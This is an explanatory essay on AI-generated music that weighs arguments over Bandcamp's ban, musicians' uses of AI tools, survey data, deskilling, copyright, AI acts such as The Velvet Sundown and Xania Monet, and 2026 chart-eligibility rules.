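Bandcamp's general manager, Dan Melnick, defended the ban by saying that music is about the process and the musician's lived experience as well as the result. *AI-Generated Music* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, quotes him comparing someone who types a prompt and claims to be a musician to someone who drives 26.2 miles and claims to be a marathon runner.

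The songwriter Nick Cave had made a fuller case three years earlier, after a reader of his newsletter, The Red Hand Files, sent him lyrics that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had written "in the style of Nick Cave". In *Issue #218 / January 2023* (2023), Cave replied that the song "sucks". He allowed that ChatGPT might one day write a song that was "on the surface, indistinguishable from an original", but argued that it would still be a kind of burlesque, because songs "arise out of suffering" and "data doesn't suffer".

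With the steps written out, the argument that Cave and Lurelin share goes roughly like this:

1. The value of a song lies partly in what its maker expressed or achieved, as well as in how it sounds.
2. Nobody can express an experience without having had experiences.
3. A music generator has had none.
4. In a fully AI-generated track, the generator settles nearly everything that could express an experience: the melody, the playing, the singing and often the words.
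5. So a fully AI-generated track lacks part of the value that a song can have, even if it sounds just like a human one.

The second step needs a generous reading. Death metal singers describe plagues and massacres they have never experienced, so requiring singers to have lived through their subjects would rule out Lurelin's own genre. He presumably means that singers who have known fear and grief can imagine the rest, which is more reasonable.

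The fourth step holds for a one-line prompt but weakens as the user contributes more. Someone might write a lyric about his father's death and have a generator set it to music and sing it. The words would express his own grief, but the catch in the singer's voice would come from the generator.

In "Artistic Crimes", a 1979 essay on forgery, the philosopher Denis Dutton defended something close to the first step. He held that a work of art is always the outcome of a performance, meaning something a person achieved, and that a forgery is objectionable because it misrepresents the achievement. In one of his examples, a listener who learns that an engineer sped up a dazzling piano recording will think less of the pianist, although the recording sounds the same.

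Dutton's account explains why people feel cheated when they discover that a singer does not exist. It gives less support to a ban, because an uploader who says that a track came from Suno has misrepresented nobody's achievement. Melnick's comparison has the same limit, since driving 26.2 miles is wrong only if the driver seeks credit for running them.

Bandcamp has a reasonable answer. A shop can decide to sell only music that people made, just as marathon organisers keep cars off the course, even when the drivers are honest, because the race is for runners. But this only justifies a rule for one shop. To conclude that nobody should make AI music anywhere, Lurelin would have to show that it does harm. Showing that it expresses very little would not be enough, because the same is true of much human music, such as hold music, and hardly anyone wants to abolish that for this reason.

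Cave also argues in his letter that a good song is the opposite of mimicry, because the writer has to break with everything he or she has done before. This second argument has nothing to do with feelings. It is a fair criticism of lyrics in the style of Nick Cave, but the reader had asked for an imitation, and a human pastiche would fail the same test. If a music generator produced something startling and new, this argument would count in its favour.

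### Samplers and drum machines

Musicians have resisted new machines before. In 1982 the Central London branch of Britain's Musicians' Union voted for a ban on synthesisers and drum machines, which members feared would replace players. Producers later built hip-hop, house and techno with drum machines and samplers, and few people now think those genres less human. Opponents of AI may prove just as short-sighted. Ronan Harris of the electronic act VNV Nation, who does not use AI to write songs, told Side-Line that a few creative people would do entirely new things with it, though he expected most to produce "slop".

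One reply, in currincy's *When Someone Tells You AI Music Is Inevitable*, a newsletter essay in defence of Bandcamp, is that earlier inventions did not threaten "the world we can make through art". That is close to assuming the conclusion. CDM gives a better reason for treating the cases differently, which is that sampling usually involved a lot of human input and manipulation. Someone had to find the two seconds of an old record worth taking, then cut them up and build something around them. A drum machine plays the pattern somebody programs into it. A person who types "sad country song about a truck" chooses a genre and a subject and leaves the rest to the generator.

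This reply defends the argument from lived experience but not the argument from collaboration, because a drum machine does let a musician work without a drummer. If Lurelin objects to AI because it removes collaborators, he should also have some objection to one-man metal projects with programmed drums.

The reply also doesn't cover musicians who put a lot of work into AI. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst invited 15 British choirs to sing from a shared songbook and built an AI choral model from the results. Herndon says she has more authorship in her models than most pop stars have in their songs. currincy is critical of her but expects her work to fall under Bandcamp's ban. Yet hundreds of people may have sung together for that model, and by Lurelin's two standards it compares well with many records made without AI.

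### Listeners who do not know

One objection is that a song can move people who don't know where it came from, and if the feeling is real, it is unclear what they have missed. A survey for Deezer found that most people cannot identify fully AI-generated tracks by ear, and the label owner who shelved his AI albums had no complaint about how they sounded. Even Cave found that one line in the ChatGPT lyrics, "I've got the fire of hell in my eyes", resonated with him, though he immediately turned it into a joke about ChatGPT.

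A widow might take comfort from a song about bereavement partly because she believes the singer has been through it too. If the track came from a music generator, her comfort was real but rested partly on a false belief. She would be entitled to mind, as she would if a condolence letter turned out to be a form letter. Sophia Omarji, a music psychologist and musician interviewed by DW, says she can enjoy an AI-generated piece. But for her, engaging with music is largely about discovering the artist and their story, and she doubts that an AI act has such a story.

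This answers the objection for listeners who care about the person behind a song. It doesn't show that anything is missing for someone who wants pleasant piano music while cooking, or for a listener who knows that a track is AI-generated and loves it anyway. The widow's case supports telling people what they are hearing, and labeling AI-generated tracks could do that without a ban.

### Where ordinary studio software ends

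Much ordinary studio software already uses AI. CMS lists pitch correction, time-stretching, vocal isolation and sound generation among the tasks AI automates. CDM adds that the latest version of Vocaloid, Yamaha's long-established singing synthesiser, uses machine learning, and that composers have used neural networks they trained themselves to make work released on Bandcamp. Herndon said of the ban that the "human / AI binary is not going to hold".

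According to currincy, the binary between music made with AI and music made without it holds whenever someone decides to uphold it. That is true for musicians choosing their own tools, but it doesn't help a Bandcamp employee judge a stranger's album.

Shear offered Side-Line a more usable test, asking whether a tool speeds up his own creative work or does the creating for him. He uses an automated service to master test mixes and live backing tracks, and a chatbot to look things up in his equipment manuals, but he will not have AI write a song. The test leaves some cases unclear, such as a generated string part under a human song, but it still separates the clear ones. Few people would struggle to see that pitch correction assists a musician's work, while a one-sentence prompt leaves the creating to the tool.

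A platform can therefore answer the objection by acting only on clear cases, as Tidal intends to do with its rule against "wholly" AI-generated tracks. Bandcamp's "substantial part" rule also covers less clear cases, where a mistake can lead to the removal of a musician's entire catalogue. Lurelin avoids this risk in his own work because he can leave out any plug-in that he isn't sure counts as generative AI.

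## The case for AI as an assistant under the musician's control

Three musicians working in Saudi Arabia told Arab News that they would let AI do part of the work as long as a person still did the creating, but they disagree about which part AI should do.

Mutasem Abualsalqan, a guitarist who performs as Mutscore, starts from much the same premise as Lurelin. "Writing and composing come from the artist's feelings," he told Arab News, and AI has none. But he thinks AI can still do jobs that need no feeling, such as writing out guitar tablature, organising ideas and checking whether a new piece accidentally resembles an old one.

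DJ El Fuego, a DJ and producer, would also let AI handle mixing, mastering and audio engineering, and he thinks newcomers could learn production techniques from it. He supports these uses as long as AI doesn't "interfere with an artist's creative instincts". One of his reasons is that independent musicians may struggle to afford professional engineers.

Lun, a musician from Riyadh who had never used AI in his own music, accepted a larger role for it in composing than Mutscore did. In Arab News' *How AI is transforming music discovery and production in Saudi Arabia* (2025), he saw no harm in artists using AI when they are stuck, if it helps them "come up with an original part on their own". He objected to AI writing a song "from A to Z", because then the artist has not composed it, "regardless of how they spin it".

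### One song from sketch to release

Suppose a singer and guitarist in Jeddah named Huda has a verse and a chorus somewhere among forty voice memos on her phone. An AI tool can sort the memos by key, tempo and the words she sang, which Mutscore would allow.

After a week, the songwriter still can't write a bridge. An idea generator has learned from many existing pieces which notes and chords tend to follow others, and it can suggest likely continuations of her verse until she likes one. Mutscore would presumably reject this use because it is composing. Lun would accept it, provided that she turns the suggestion into something of her own. His answer is less clear if she uses a suggestion unchanged, because AI hasn't written the whole song, but she hasn't come up with an original part either.

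*Amuse* (2024) describes an experiment with a tool of this kind. People felt more in control writing songs with it than with only Aria, another songwriting assistant, but rated their songs about equally good either way. Since they had AI help both times, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done as well without any.

Huda's best take is a phone recording of her voice and guitar together, and the guitar is too loud. Stem separation software can separate the two. Developers train it on songds for which they have both the finished mix and the separate parts, or stems. It learns to estimate how much of the sound at each moment and frequency belongs to each source, such as the voice, drums or bass, and divides the recording accordingly. The estimate is less certain where two sources overlap, so a faint trace of the guitar may remain behind the voice. None of the three musicians mentioned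 stem separation, but it adds no notes to the song, and it is hard to see why any of them would refuse it. Fairplay, an act interviewed in *SWANA Artists & Industry Leaders Share Their Thoughts on AI in Music* (Issa, 2025), has used AI both to isolate vocals and to generate percussion.

A second guitarist now needs the part in writing. Transcription software works out when each note begins and its pitch, then writes it down as notation or as MIDI, a digital list of notes that other software can play and edit. For tablature, the software also has to choose where the player's fingers should go, because the same note can occur on several strings. On an electric guitar, the note of the thinnest open string also occurs on at least four others. The software will sometimes choose badly, but a guitarist will notice at once, so this is a sensible job to delegate.

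The resemblance check Mutscore wants is riskier to rely on. Software can compare Huda's melody with a catalogue of existing music, and a match gives her a reason to listen again. Finding no match is less informative, because the song she half remembers may not be in the catalogue.

The next steps are mixing, which balances the recorded parts against one another, and then mastering, which adjusts the tone and loudness of the whole. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a case study of students making music with AI, includes the automatic mastering service LANDR among its examples. Such a service analyses the finished mix, compares it with what it has learned from other recordings, and adjusts the balance of bass and treble, the difference between loud and quiet passages, and the overall level. El Fuego would let it do this, but how bright or loud a record should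 be is partly a matter of taste, so he could reasonably ask Huda to compare the result with her own mix before she accepts it.

When she releases the song, she can use Spotify's AI Credits to declare any part that AI generated. If she had instead typed a description into Suno and released the result, she wouldn't have composed the song by the standards of either Mutscore or Lun.

### How many musicians use AI, and for what

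Survey estimates range from about a third of musicians to nearly nine in ten. Some of these estimates come from collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters and composers. These societies don't sell music software, but they campaign for AI companies to pay their members. Teosto's *AI in the music industry 2025* (2025) covers Finland, SAMRO (2026) surveyed members in Southern Africa, and Creative Industries News (2025) reports on a study by the Spanish society SGAE.

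Other estimates come from companies with something to sell. The mastering service LANDR published *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025). Moises, a practice and stem-separation app, produced *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) with the research firm Water & Music. *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026) comes from Muse Group, which owns the audio editor Audacity and the notation program MuseScore. Sonarworks, which sells an AI voice tool, paid for the survey that Inglis reported in the magazine Sound On Sound, in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*. Tracklib, which has the opposite interest because it sells samples of human-made music, titled its results *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025).

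| Survey | Respondents | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGAE | 1,257 members, winter 2024–25 | Having used AI tools | 34% |
| Teosto | 1,108 people in Finnish music, winter 2024–25 | Having used AI in creating music | 35% |
| LANDR | 1,241 people from its own community, autumn 2025 | Using AI anywhere in the workflow, including promotion | 87% |
| Tracklib | 1,734 producers, published November 2025 | "Do you currently use AI in your music production?" | 32% |
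| Moises and Water & Music | 1,525 musicians, about 80% recruited through Moises, late 2025 | "Have you used AI for music-related work in the last 12 months?" | 67% |
| Inglis | Almost 1,200 music creators, published February 2026 | Regular use | About 20%, with about half using it occasionally or experimentally |
| Muse Group | 1,200 of its own users, March 2026 | Use of an AI feature in a music tool in the last three months | 70% |
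| SAMRO | 502 members, April 2026 | Having used any AI tool, including ChatGPT | 65% |

None of these surveys used a random sample of musicians. LANDR, Moises and Muse Group mostly asked people who already used their software. Sound On Sound's *Sonarworks & SOS AI Survey* was open to anyone and offered prizes, including headphones. Inglis is confident that the results are representative, because over 70 per cent of respondents were professionals with more than ten years' experience. But experienced people with strong feelings about AI may also have been the most likely to respond.

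Survey results depend about as much on how use is defined as on who is sampled. Teosto's figure rises from 35 to 47 per cent if it includes marketing, cover art and other work around the music. Among those who used AI to create music, four in five used it "very little" or "fairly little". In Southern Africa, 34 per cent of SAMRO's respondents had tried Suno, but 77.5 per cent said none of the works they had registered involved AI. It seems likely that most musicians have now tried AI, but that far fewer depend on it.

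The survey results are more consistent on what musicians use AI for. Among Tracklib's AI users, 75 per cent used stem separation and 54 per cent used mastering tools, while only 6 per cent of producers used tools that generate whole songs. Stem separation was also the most common use in the survey by Moises and Water & Music, at 71 per cent of AI users, compared with 24 per cent for generating full songs. That result alone would be weak evidence, because Moises recruited most of the sample through a stem-separation app, but Tracklib has no such app and found the same order.

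Nearly as many musicians use AI for composition as for engineering, however. Berklee, a music college in Boston, surveyed musicians, video creators and marketers in 2026 with support from the software company Adobe. Radio Facts' *Berklee Study Examines the Growing Role of Video and AI in Music* reports that 32.8 per cent of the musicians used AI for mixing and mastering, 32.5 per cent for ideas and 30.9 per cent for lyrics. In Finland, composing and writing lyrics were slightly more common uses than recording, editing and mixing. Many musicians therefore use AI in ways that fall outside Mutscore's limit but within Lun's.

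When Muse Group surveyed its users, approval of AI fell as the software took over more of the song. Seventy per cent would accept AI for cleaning up audio, 58 per cent for transcription, 54 per cent for suggesting chords, 37 per cent for lyrics and 32 per cent for finishing the piece. Given a choice between control and speed, 93 per cent chose control.

Muse Group's publicity overstates musicians' opposition to AI. *Do Musicians Really Hate AI?* reports that 82 per cent of musicians don't want AI generating their music. In the question behind that figure, 18 per cent chose "generation, as long as I can guide and edit it" over more limited uses, and Muse Group counted everyone else as opposed, including those who answered "not sure". Asked directly about generative AI in the same survey, 67 per cent of respondents were open to it and 17 per cent were against. Tracklib also reports 82 per cent,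 but its figure is the share of producers who said they were against generating full songs from text prompts.

### Whether musicians would lose their skills

El Fuego supports AI as an assistant, but he fears that if musicians come to rely on it for everything, later generations could slowly become unable to play an instrument or write their own music. About a quarter of Muse Group's respondents also worried about losing skills or becoming dependent on AI.

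There is very little controlled research on this in music. A good test would take two similar groups of musicians, give one of them AI tools for a year or more, then have both groups play and compose without them. No such study seems to have been published. Nogueira and Qin (2025), who studied AI practice apps and violin students' belief in their own ability, describe research on the psychological effects of AI in music learning as limited. *ComposeOn Academy* (2025) tested people's knowledge of music theory before and after they used a composing tool or Suno. Such a test can show what people learn from a tool, but a decline in an experienced musician's ability would take much longer to appear.

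*MusicScaffold* (2025) reports the most worrying results from music. When a music generator gave adolescents something they didn't like, they generated again without changing anything in 81.3 per cent of cases and switched to another preset template in 13.8 per cent. Only 1.3 per cent of their adjustments were deliberate changes, such as adding a violin or altering the tempo. These students were learning little about how to get the music they wanted. But they may have had few musical skills to lose, and they were using the sort of tool that Lun and Mutscore would keep out of composition anyway.

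The evidence from other fields is stronger. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling, describes a study in which doctors became substantially worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure to AI assistance. It also discusses an experiment with 52 novice software engineers and a comparison of people writing essays with AI, with a search engine or unaided. Essay writing is probably the closest of the three tasks to songwriting. The paper concludes that over-reliance on AI can erode existing skills and hinder people from acquiring new ones.

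The doctors got worse at the task AI had been helping them with. If musicians are similar, automatic mastering would make Huda worse at recognizing a good master but not at playing guitar. El Fuego's fear about playing and composing would then apply mainly to tools that supply parts and songs, and much less to the engineering tools he recommends.

Engineering skills would still suffer. Inglis reports that producers already see transcription, manual editing and noise reduction as increasingly redundant, and that a significant number regard basic mixing as optional. The same producers consider critical listening essential. It is unclear how a newcomer would learn to listen critically without doing much basic mixing.

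Even using software to write tablature can deprive a musician of useful practice. Mutscore loses almost nothing if software writes out a riff he has just composed, but a beginner who has it write out someone else's solo misses hours of working out the notes by ear, which is how many guitarists train their hearing.

Some tools probably make people practise more. A bassist who can isolate the bass line of a favourite record, for example, has a good reason to pick up the instrument. In the Moises survey, 40 per cent of AI users said that AI had helped them learn more songs, the most commonly named benefit, and 25 per cent said they had learned new production techniques. These are the users' own impressions, though, and most of the users came through a company that sells a practice app.

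Among Muse Group's users aged 18 to 24, the generation that El Fuego worries about, 28 per cent opposed AI features, a much larger share than in any older group. Fewer than half had used one in the previous three months.

El Fuego's rule is that AI should help artists "develop their skills, not replace them". A mastering tool that shows Huda what it changed, and lets her undo each change and hear the difference, could meet that standard. One that just returns a finished file teaches her very little. Hussein Sohh, a music supervisor interviewed by Issa, accepts AI for tedious tasks but thinks relying on it entirely could limit creativity and make the results more alike.

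### Engineers and session players

El Fuego's argument is that AI saves independent musicians money, but an engineer might have earned the fee they save on mastering. One customer quoted by LANDR uses AI "as if it was a band of session musicians". Another, whose singing is "terrible", generates a voice instead of getting someone else to sing.

Defenders can reply that cheap tools mostly serve people who would never have hired anyone. If Huda has no budget, she would have released her song unmastered or not at all, and no engineer has lost a fee. But this cannot be true of everyone, because 19.7 per cent of AI users in the Moises survey said that AI had helped them spend less on studio time or session musicians. The survey doesn't show how much they saved or separate spending on studios from spending on musicians.

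Musicians with the least money are not the heaviest users of AI. Moises and Water & Music found that 78 per cent of professionals used AI, compared with 60 per cent of hobbyists. Interspace Music's *Study Finds Significant Artist Adoption of AI Tools* reports a similar gap in Berklee's survey, with 92 per cent of full-time creators using AI and 56 per cent of artists early in their careers. Full-time musicians are the most likely to have paid engineers and players before.

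Many of these professionals are engineers and session players themselves, though, and an AI tool may help them work faster without replacing them. Almost three-fifths of the respondents in Inglis's article saw potential for AI to speed up or automate tedious work such as vocal tuning and drum editing. Anderton (2026), in *Craig Anderton's Open Channel*, likewise sees real potential for AI to speed up studio work. An engineer who finishes in half the time can charge less and take on more records, but will earn as much as before only if enough extra work comes in.

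Musicians' reports of their income don't settle whether that is happening. Among those in the Moises survey who earn money from music, 26 per cent said AI had increased their income and fewer than 4 per cent said AI had reduced it. In Teosto's survey, more than three-quarters of respondents believed AI had already reduced their income. The two surveys drew on very different groups, and neither separates engineers and session players from everyone else.

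The small jobs are the easiest to replace, but young engineers learn the trade by working on cheap demos for unknown bands. If musicians use software for that work instead, established engineers may keep their best clients while fewer people learn the skills to take over from them. Those skills could then disappear much as El Fuego fears, even if every musician who used AI remained fully in control of it.

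Keeping the musician in control doesn't help the people that musician would otherwise have hired. If Huda generates a bass line, no bassist gets the work, even if she can edit the line freely. Lurelin's argument from collaboration applies here too, but El Fuego's position is compatible with it, since Huda could let software master her record and spend the savings on a bassist.

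## The case for fully AI-generated music

Siddiq "Sidney" Malik, a filmmaker who uses AI in music, told Arab News in March 2025 that AI was "more than just a basic tool". He liked its low cost and its ability to break down language barriers, and he expected it to bring "a new era of accessibility and artistic expression".

Malik did not say how, but a music generator can supply whatever parts of a recording a person can't make. Someone who had only the words used to need a tune, a singer, players and a studio, and had to learn to do the rest, pay for it or persuade friends to help. With a generator, a poet in Riyadh who can't sing could hear her poem sung the same day, and in Spanish too if a friend translated it.

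Many nominees at the first AI Music Awards, held in Los Angeles on 13 November 2026, said they had stories to tell but lacked some of the skills to set them to music, according to Reuters' *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators* (2026). Even Omarji, the psychologist who keeps AI out of her own songs, told DW that AI could help people who have something to offer but don't fit the industry's standards.

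This argument holds even if generated songs are not as good as human ones. A man who generates a song for his daughter's wedding has gained something even if no stranger would want to hear it.

Generator companies make the same argument, and they profit from it. Suno says it wants anyone to be able to make great music. Its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, went further on a podcast in January 2025, saying that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. Suno sells subscriptions, so people who give up learning an instrument are potential customers. Shulman's remark is probably truer of them than of people who kept playing.

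The artist Gawdat gave a different reason to Issa, who collected musicians' views for the online magazine CairoScene in 2025: "Nobody cares how you made the track as long as it sounds great" and makes people dance. This is a sensible rule for a dance floor, but it is too strong as a claim about all listeners, since some do care.

Gawdat also said that AI could never make a track "from A-Z alone", because it needs a person to find the right prompt. Lun, the Riyadh musician, used nearly the same phrase to describe when an artist has stopped composing. They disagree about whether writing the prompt counts as making the music. But if only the sound matters, as Gawdat says, it shouldn't matter whether anybody guided the AI.

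Malik also warned that musicians who refuse AI will have to compete with it, "which will be impossible". That may persuade a worried musician to subscribe, but it gives listeners no reason to value the resulting music. It is also in tension with his assurance that AI music isn't about replacing human creativity.

### The Velvet Sundown, Xania Monet and Breaking Rust

Press accounts treat all three acts' recordings as fully AI-generated, but the acts differ in how much a person contributed and how much the public could find out.

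The Velvet Sundown released its first two albums on 5 and 20 June 2025, according to McLaughlin's *Seemingly AI band racks up over 400,000 monthly listeners* (2025). Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reports that the songs reached listeners through Discover Weekly. Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* names four band members, including the singer Gabe Farrow and the percussionist Orion "Rio" Del Mar, but none of them existed. The band's audience peaked at more than 1.4 million monthly listeners around the release of its third album in July.

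That month the band's Spotify page began to describe a project "guided by human creative direction" and made with the support of AI. American Songwriter's *Viral Indie Rock Band With Over 1 Million Monthly Spotify Listeners* quotes the page as adding, "This isn't a trick – it's a mirror." The statement did not explain what the human direction involved. A supposed spokesman, Andrew Frelon, had already told Rolling Stone that the band was an AI fabrication, but Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* reports that he was a hoaxer with no connection to the band.

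The act's audience has since shrunk. MusicRadar's *Meet the AI 'artist' that's earning four times the average wage* reported 268,000 monthly listeners in late 2025, and Kapwing, a video-editing company, counted 123,007 in its 2026 study, more than 90 per cent below the peak. Curiosity must account for much of the peak, and plenty of human acts fade as fast after going viral, so the fall doesn't show that people left because of the AI.

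Xania Monet is the project of Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi. Jones says the "lyrics are 100% me". According to Kapwing, she puts one of her poems into an AI app and asks for an R&B tempo, a soulful female voice and the instruments she prefers. The app, Suno, supplies the singing and the accompaniment.

Xania Monet's song "How Was I Supposed to Know?" topped Billboard's R&B Digital Song Sales chart, according to MusicRadar's *Even Better Than The Real Thing*. In November 2025 it entered the Adult R&B Airplay chart at number 30, which made Monet the first known AI act on a Billboard radio chart. The Needle Drop's *AI 'artist' Xania Monet debuts on multiple Billboard charts* reported that she had 1.2 million monthly Spotify listeners. She also has a contract with Hallwood Media. Bidding for it reportedly reached $3 million, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Xania Monet Wins Four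 at the First AI Music Awards*, though news reports often give that figure as the contract's value.

Jones talks openly about her method and collects the prizes herself, but people who hear the song on the radio hear a soulful voice and aren't told how it was made.

Monet won artist, song and album of the year at the awards in November 2026. The voters were other AI artists, all members of the Sonic Intelligence Academy, a company that runs AI music charts. The prizes therefore show how Jones's peers regard her, and outsiders may be less welcoming. Romel Murphy, a music executive who had brought Monet to radio, told the audience that iHeartRadio had pulled her from its stations because she is AI, and called this gatekeeping.

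Much less is known about Breaking Rust. Its song "Walk My Walk" topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart for the week of 8 November 2025, when the act had over 2.3 million monthly listeners on Spotify, according to CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025). Spotify's credits listed Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor. Taste of Country found so little about him that it wondered whether he was AI too. It is unclear whether Taylor wrote the words or only the prompt, because a songwriting credit doesn't distinguish between the two.

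Breaking Rust has evidently kept finding listeners. PopCrush's *AI Country Artists Are Making a Jaw-Dropping Amount of Money*, drawing on Kapwing's study, reported in August 2026 that the act had 79.4 million Spotify streams and 71.7 million YouTube views, worth an estimated $469,963. Kapwing multiplied the plays by a flat rate for each service, so Taylor's real income could be quite different. But the plays alone are good evidence for Gawdat's view, because the act found a large audience even though it has almost no visible maker and sings what Moderelli calls fairly run-of-the-mill country in *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* (2025).

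### How few sales a number one can need

The country chart that Breaking Rust topped counts only one week of paid downloads in the United States, not streams or radio play. Most people now stream their music, so a song can reach the top with very few downloads. Headlines often reported this as an AI song topping the country chart.

Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) cites estimates that Breaking Rust had about 3,000 sales in its first week at number one. Just over 2,000 sales were enough for the top spot the following week, according to TechRound, and around 1,000 put another AI act, Cain Walker, at number three. VICE reports that 1,000 downloads got a song by ChildPets Galore to number 14 on the equivalent Christian chart.

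At a typical price of $1.29, 3,000 downloads cost less than $4,000. Nobody has shown that anyone bought "Walk My Walk" in bulk, and its streams suggest it didn't need bulk purchases. But a few thousand purchases are weak evidence of what country fans like. For comparison, Michigan Public described 12,000 sales in a week as unusually large for "Choosin' Texas", a major hit in February 2026. The Hot 100, the main American chart, also counts streams and radio play.

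Monet's number 30 on the radio chart is arguably the greater achievement, because radio stations had to choose to play her. Reaching the Hot 100 is greater still, and Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" did so in 2026. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) describes that song as AI-generated.

### Who owns the song

In the United States, nobody may own the copyright in most fully AI-generated music. A recorded song normally carries two copyrights, one in the composition (the tune and words) and one in the recording. In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects what a human author has expressed, and that with current tools a prompt alone doesn't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author.

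The Copyright Office starts from the old rule that copyright covers the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. A prompt such as "sad country song about a truck" is an idea. The generator produces the tune, chords and vocal delivery, and the same prompt will produce a different song next time. In the Office's view, repeatedly rewriting the prompt and keeping the best result doesn't make the user the author, because the user is still choosing among expressions the system produced.

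Lyrics written by a person remain protected by copyright when a generator sings them. Someone who creatively arranges pieces of several generated recordings can also own the arrangement, and someone who adds a guitar solo can own the solo, but neither gains any right over the generated material.

Using AI in a vocal doesn't by itself rule out copyright protection. The U.S. Copyright Office registered a recording by Randy Travis, a country singer with limited speech after a stroke, because AI was used as a tool to recreate his voice over another singer's performance.

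In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The inventor Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture, so the judges did not have to decide how much human work is enough. Jason Allen raised that question in a 2024 lawsuit over his prize-winning picture, which he says he made using at least 624 prompts.

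Under the Office's approach, Jones holds the copyright in the lyrics she wrote for Monet. She could sue a singer who recorded them without permission, but she would probably have no claim against a rival who put new words over Suno's backing track. Kapwing reports that record labels' rush to sign her slowed a little once it became clear that her use of Suno might have compromised the rights. Taylor's rights depend on whether he wrote the lyrics to "Walk My Walk", and The Velvet Sundown's depend on what "human creative direction" involved.

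Suno's terms can allow a subscriber to sell a song, but they cannot create a copyright in it. That limit matters most when somebody copies the song, since a streaming service can pay royalties on a track without establishing who wrote each part. Several lawsuits concern a separate dispute over whether generator companies may train on other people's recordings.

### Whether the maker is an artist or a customer

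Prompting an AI is like telling a painter to make the sky stormier. However good the advice, the person giving it is a customer. The Copyright Office made a similar comparison in 2023, when it likened prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. The R&B singer Kehlani objected because of the work that goes into a career in the arts. In a video about Monet, quoted by Kapwing, she said that people had "trained for, slept on the floor for" such careers, and that she did not respect AI in the arts.

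People at the awards answered that AI music also takes real artistry and hours of prompting, according to Reuters. The comedian Willonius Hatcher, who performs as King Willonius, has said that he feeds his own lyrics into a generator, listens, decides what he dislikes and tries again until he has a version he thinks people will enjoy.

Choosing among generated songs takes taste, and record producers are paid partly for theirs. But the time someone spends choosing is weak evidence that they made the music. They would have a stronger claim if listeners could hear a contribution in the finished song and trace it back to them.

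Jones is an artist as a lyricist, like Bernie Taupin, who writes words that Elton John sets to music. For the tune and the singing, she is closer to a customer, because she asks for a soulful female voice and Suno generates the performance. "Artist of the year" is therefore a generous title, although the award's name does include "AI". Whether Taylor is an artist on Breaking Rust's songs can't be judged until someone learns what Taylor did to make them.

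Philippe Pasquier, who directs a laboratory for creative AI in Vancouver, told DW that AI systems aren't creative, but that making a machine that makes art is itself an artistic practice. This is a good defence of Herndon and Dryhurst, who built their own choral model, but a weaker defence of someone who pays Suno a monthly fee.

Defenders can also concede that the person who generates a song is not an artist. They can still argue that people should be free to generate music and others free to like it, just as guests may enjoy a cake that the host ordered rather than baked. That defence would not satisfy the nominees in Los Angeles, who wanted recognition as well as the freedom to make their music.

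### Songs by people who do not exist

In "Walk My Walk", a rough-voiced man sings that he "ain't selling my soul for a seat at your table". The voice is AI-generated, and listeners who admired the man's defiance might feel foolish on finding out.

Makers of AI acts can argue that singers have always invented characters. Johnny Cash sang about shooting a man in Reno, though he never shot anyone, and the four members of Gorillaz are cartoons. But audiences could easily find out who was really singing, and knowing this didn't spoil the music. The Velvet Sundown gave its invented members names and faces and only later called the project an "artistic provocation". A hoax can be art, but people who heard the albums in June had no way of knowing that the band was one.

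The objection is therefore to concealment, and a maker can answer it by being open. Jones has done so while keeping the character, which she describes as an extension of herself. Lawrence recounts that Olivia B. Moore read a poem at the awards instead of singing or miming her generated song "Love Notes". A dancer performed as she read, and she then handed handwritten love notes to the crowd.

Other winners chose to remain anonymous. The rapper Slime Dot, an avatar, accepted two prizes in a recorded video, and the person behind the act has not been publicly named. Anonymity becomes deceptive when the maker invents a person and lets listeners believe that person is real. Spotify's AI Persona badge is meant to cover such cases.

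### What chart compilers allow

Chart compilers at first dealt with AI songs one at a time. In November 2025, Billboard kept "I Run", a dance hit with AI-altered vocals, off the Hot 100. DJRobBlog contrasts that decision with Billboard's acceptance of Breaking Rust on a smaller chart. *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts* (Milmo, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Sweden's official chart excluded a folk-pop song by Jacub that had topped the country's Spotify rankings.

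On 29 July 2026, the three major record companies and several independents proposed that AI-assisted tracks could chart but entirely AI-generated ones could not, according to Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026). The next day IFPI (2026), which represents the recording industry worldwide, announced similar principles for official charts. To qualify, a recording must be "substantially human made" and raise no suspicion of manipulation, and any AI services used must be authorised and lawful. It must also disclose its use of AI to listeners where laws or industry standards require this.

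The first of these conditions protects human artistry and would exclude a fully AI-generated track even if it came from a licensed generator. The second protects rights holders and could exclude a human singer who used an unlicensed tool on one backing part. IFPI's members stand to gain from both conditions because they own catalogues that compete with AI music and are developing their own licensed AI services.

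ARIA, which compiles Australia's charts, adopted the human-made test and the manipulation test starting with the chart dated 31 August (ARIA, 2026). It did not list authorisation as a separate condition, although its chief executive criticised "unlicensed AI output". Artists can contest an exclusion with evidence, and ARIA can take back a number one award. When the rule was introduced, a version of "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums was a long-running hit in Australia (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*).

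In an example from ARIA, a track with an AI lead vocal cannot chart, but one with a human lead and AI backing vocals may qualify, according to RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts* (2026). By that test, Monet cannot chart in Australia even though Jones wrote every word, while a human singer who recorded lyrics by ChatGPT apparently could. *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), a guest post in Hypebot, points out that the new rules examine the recording and ignore AI in the writing. Chart compilers have a practical excuse, since a generated voice leaves evidence in the audio, while a generated lyric may leave no evidence that anyone could check.

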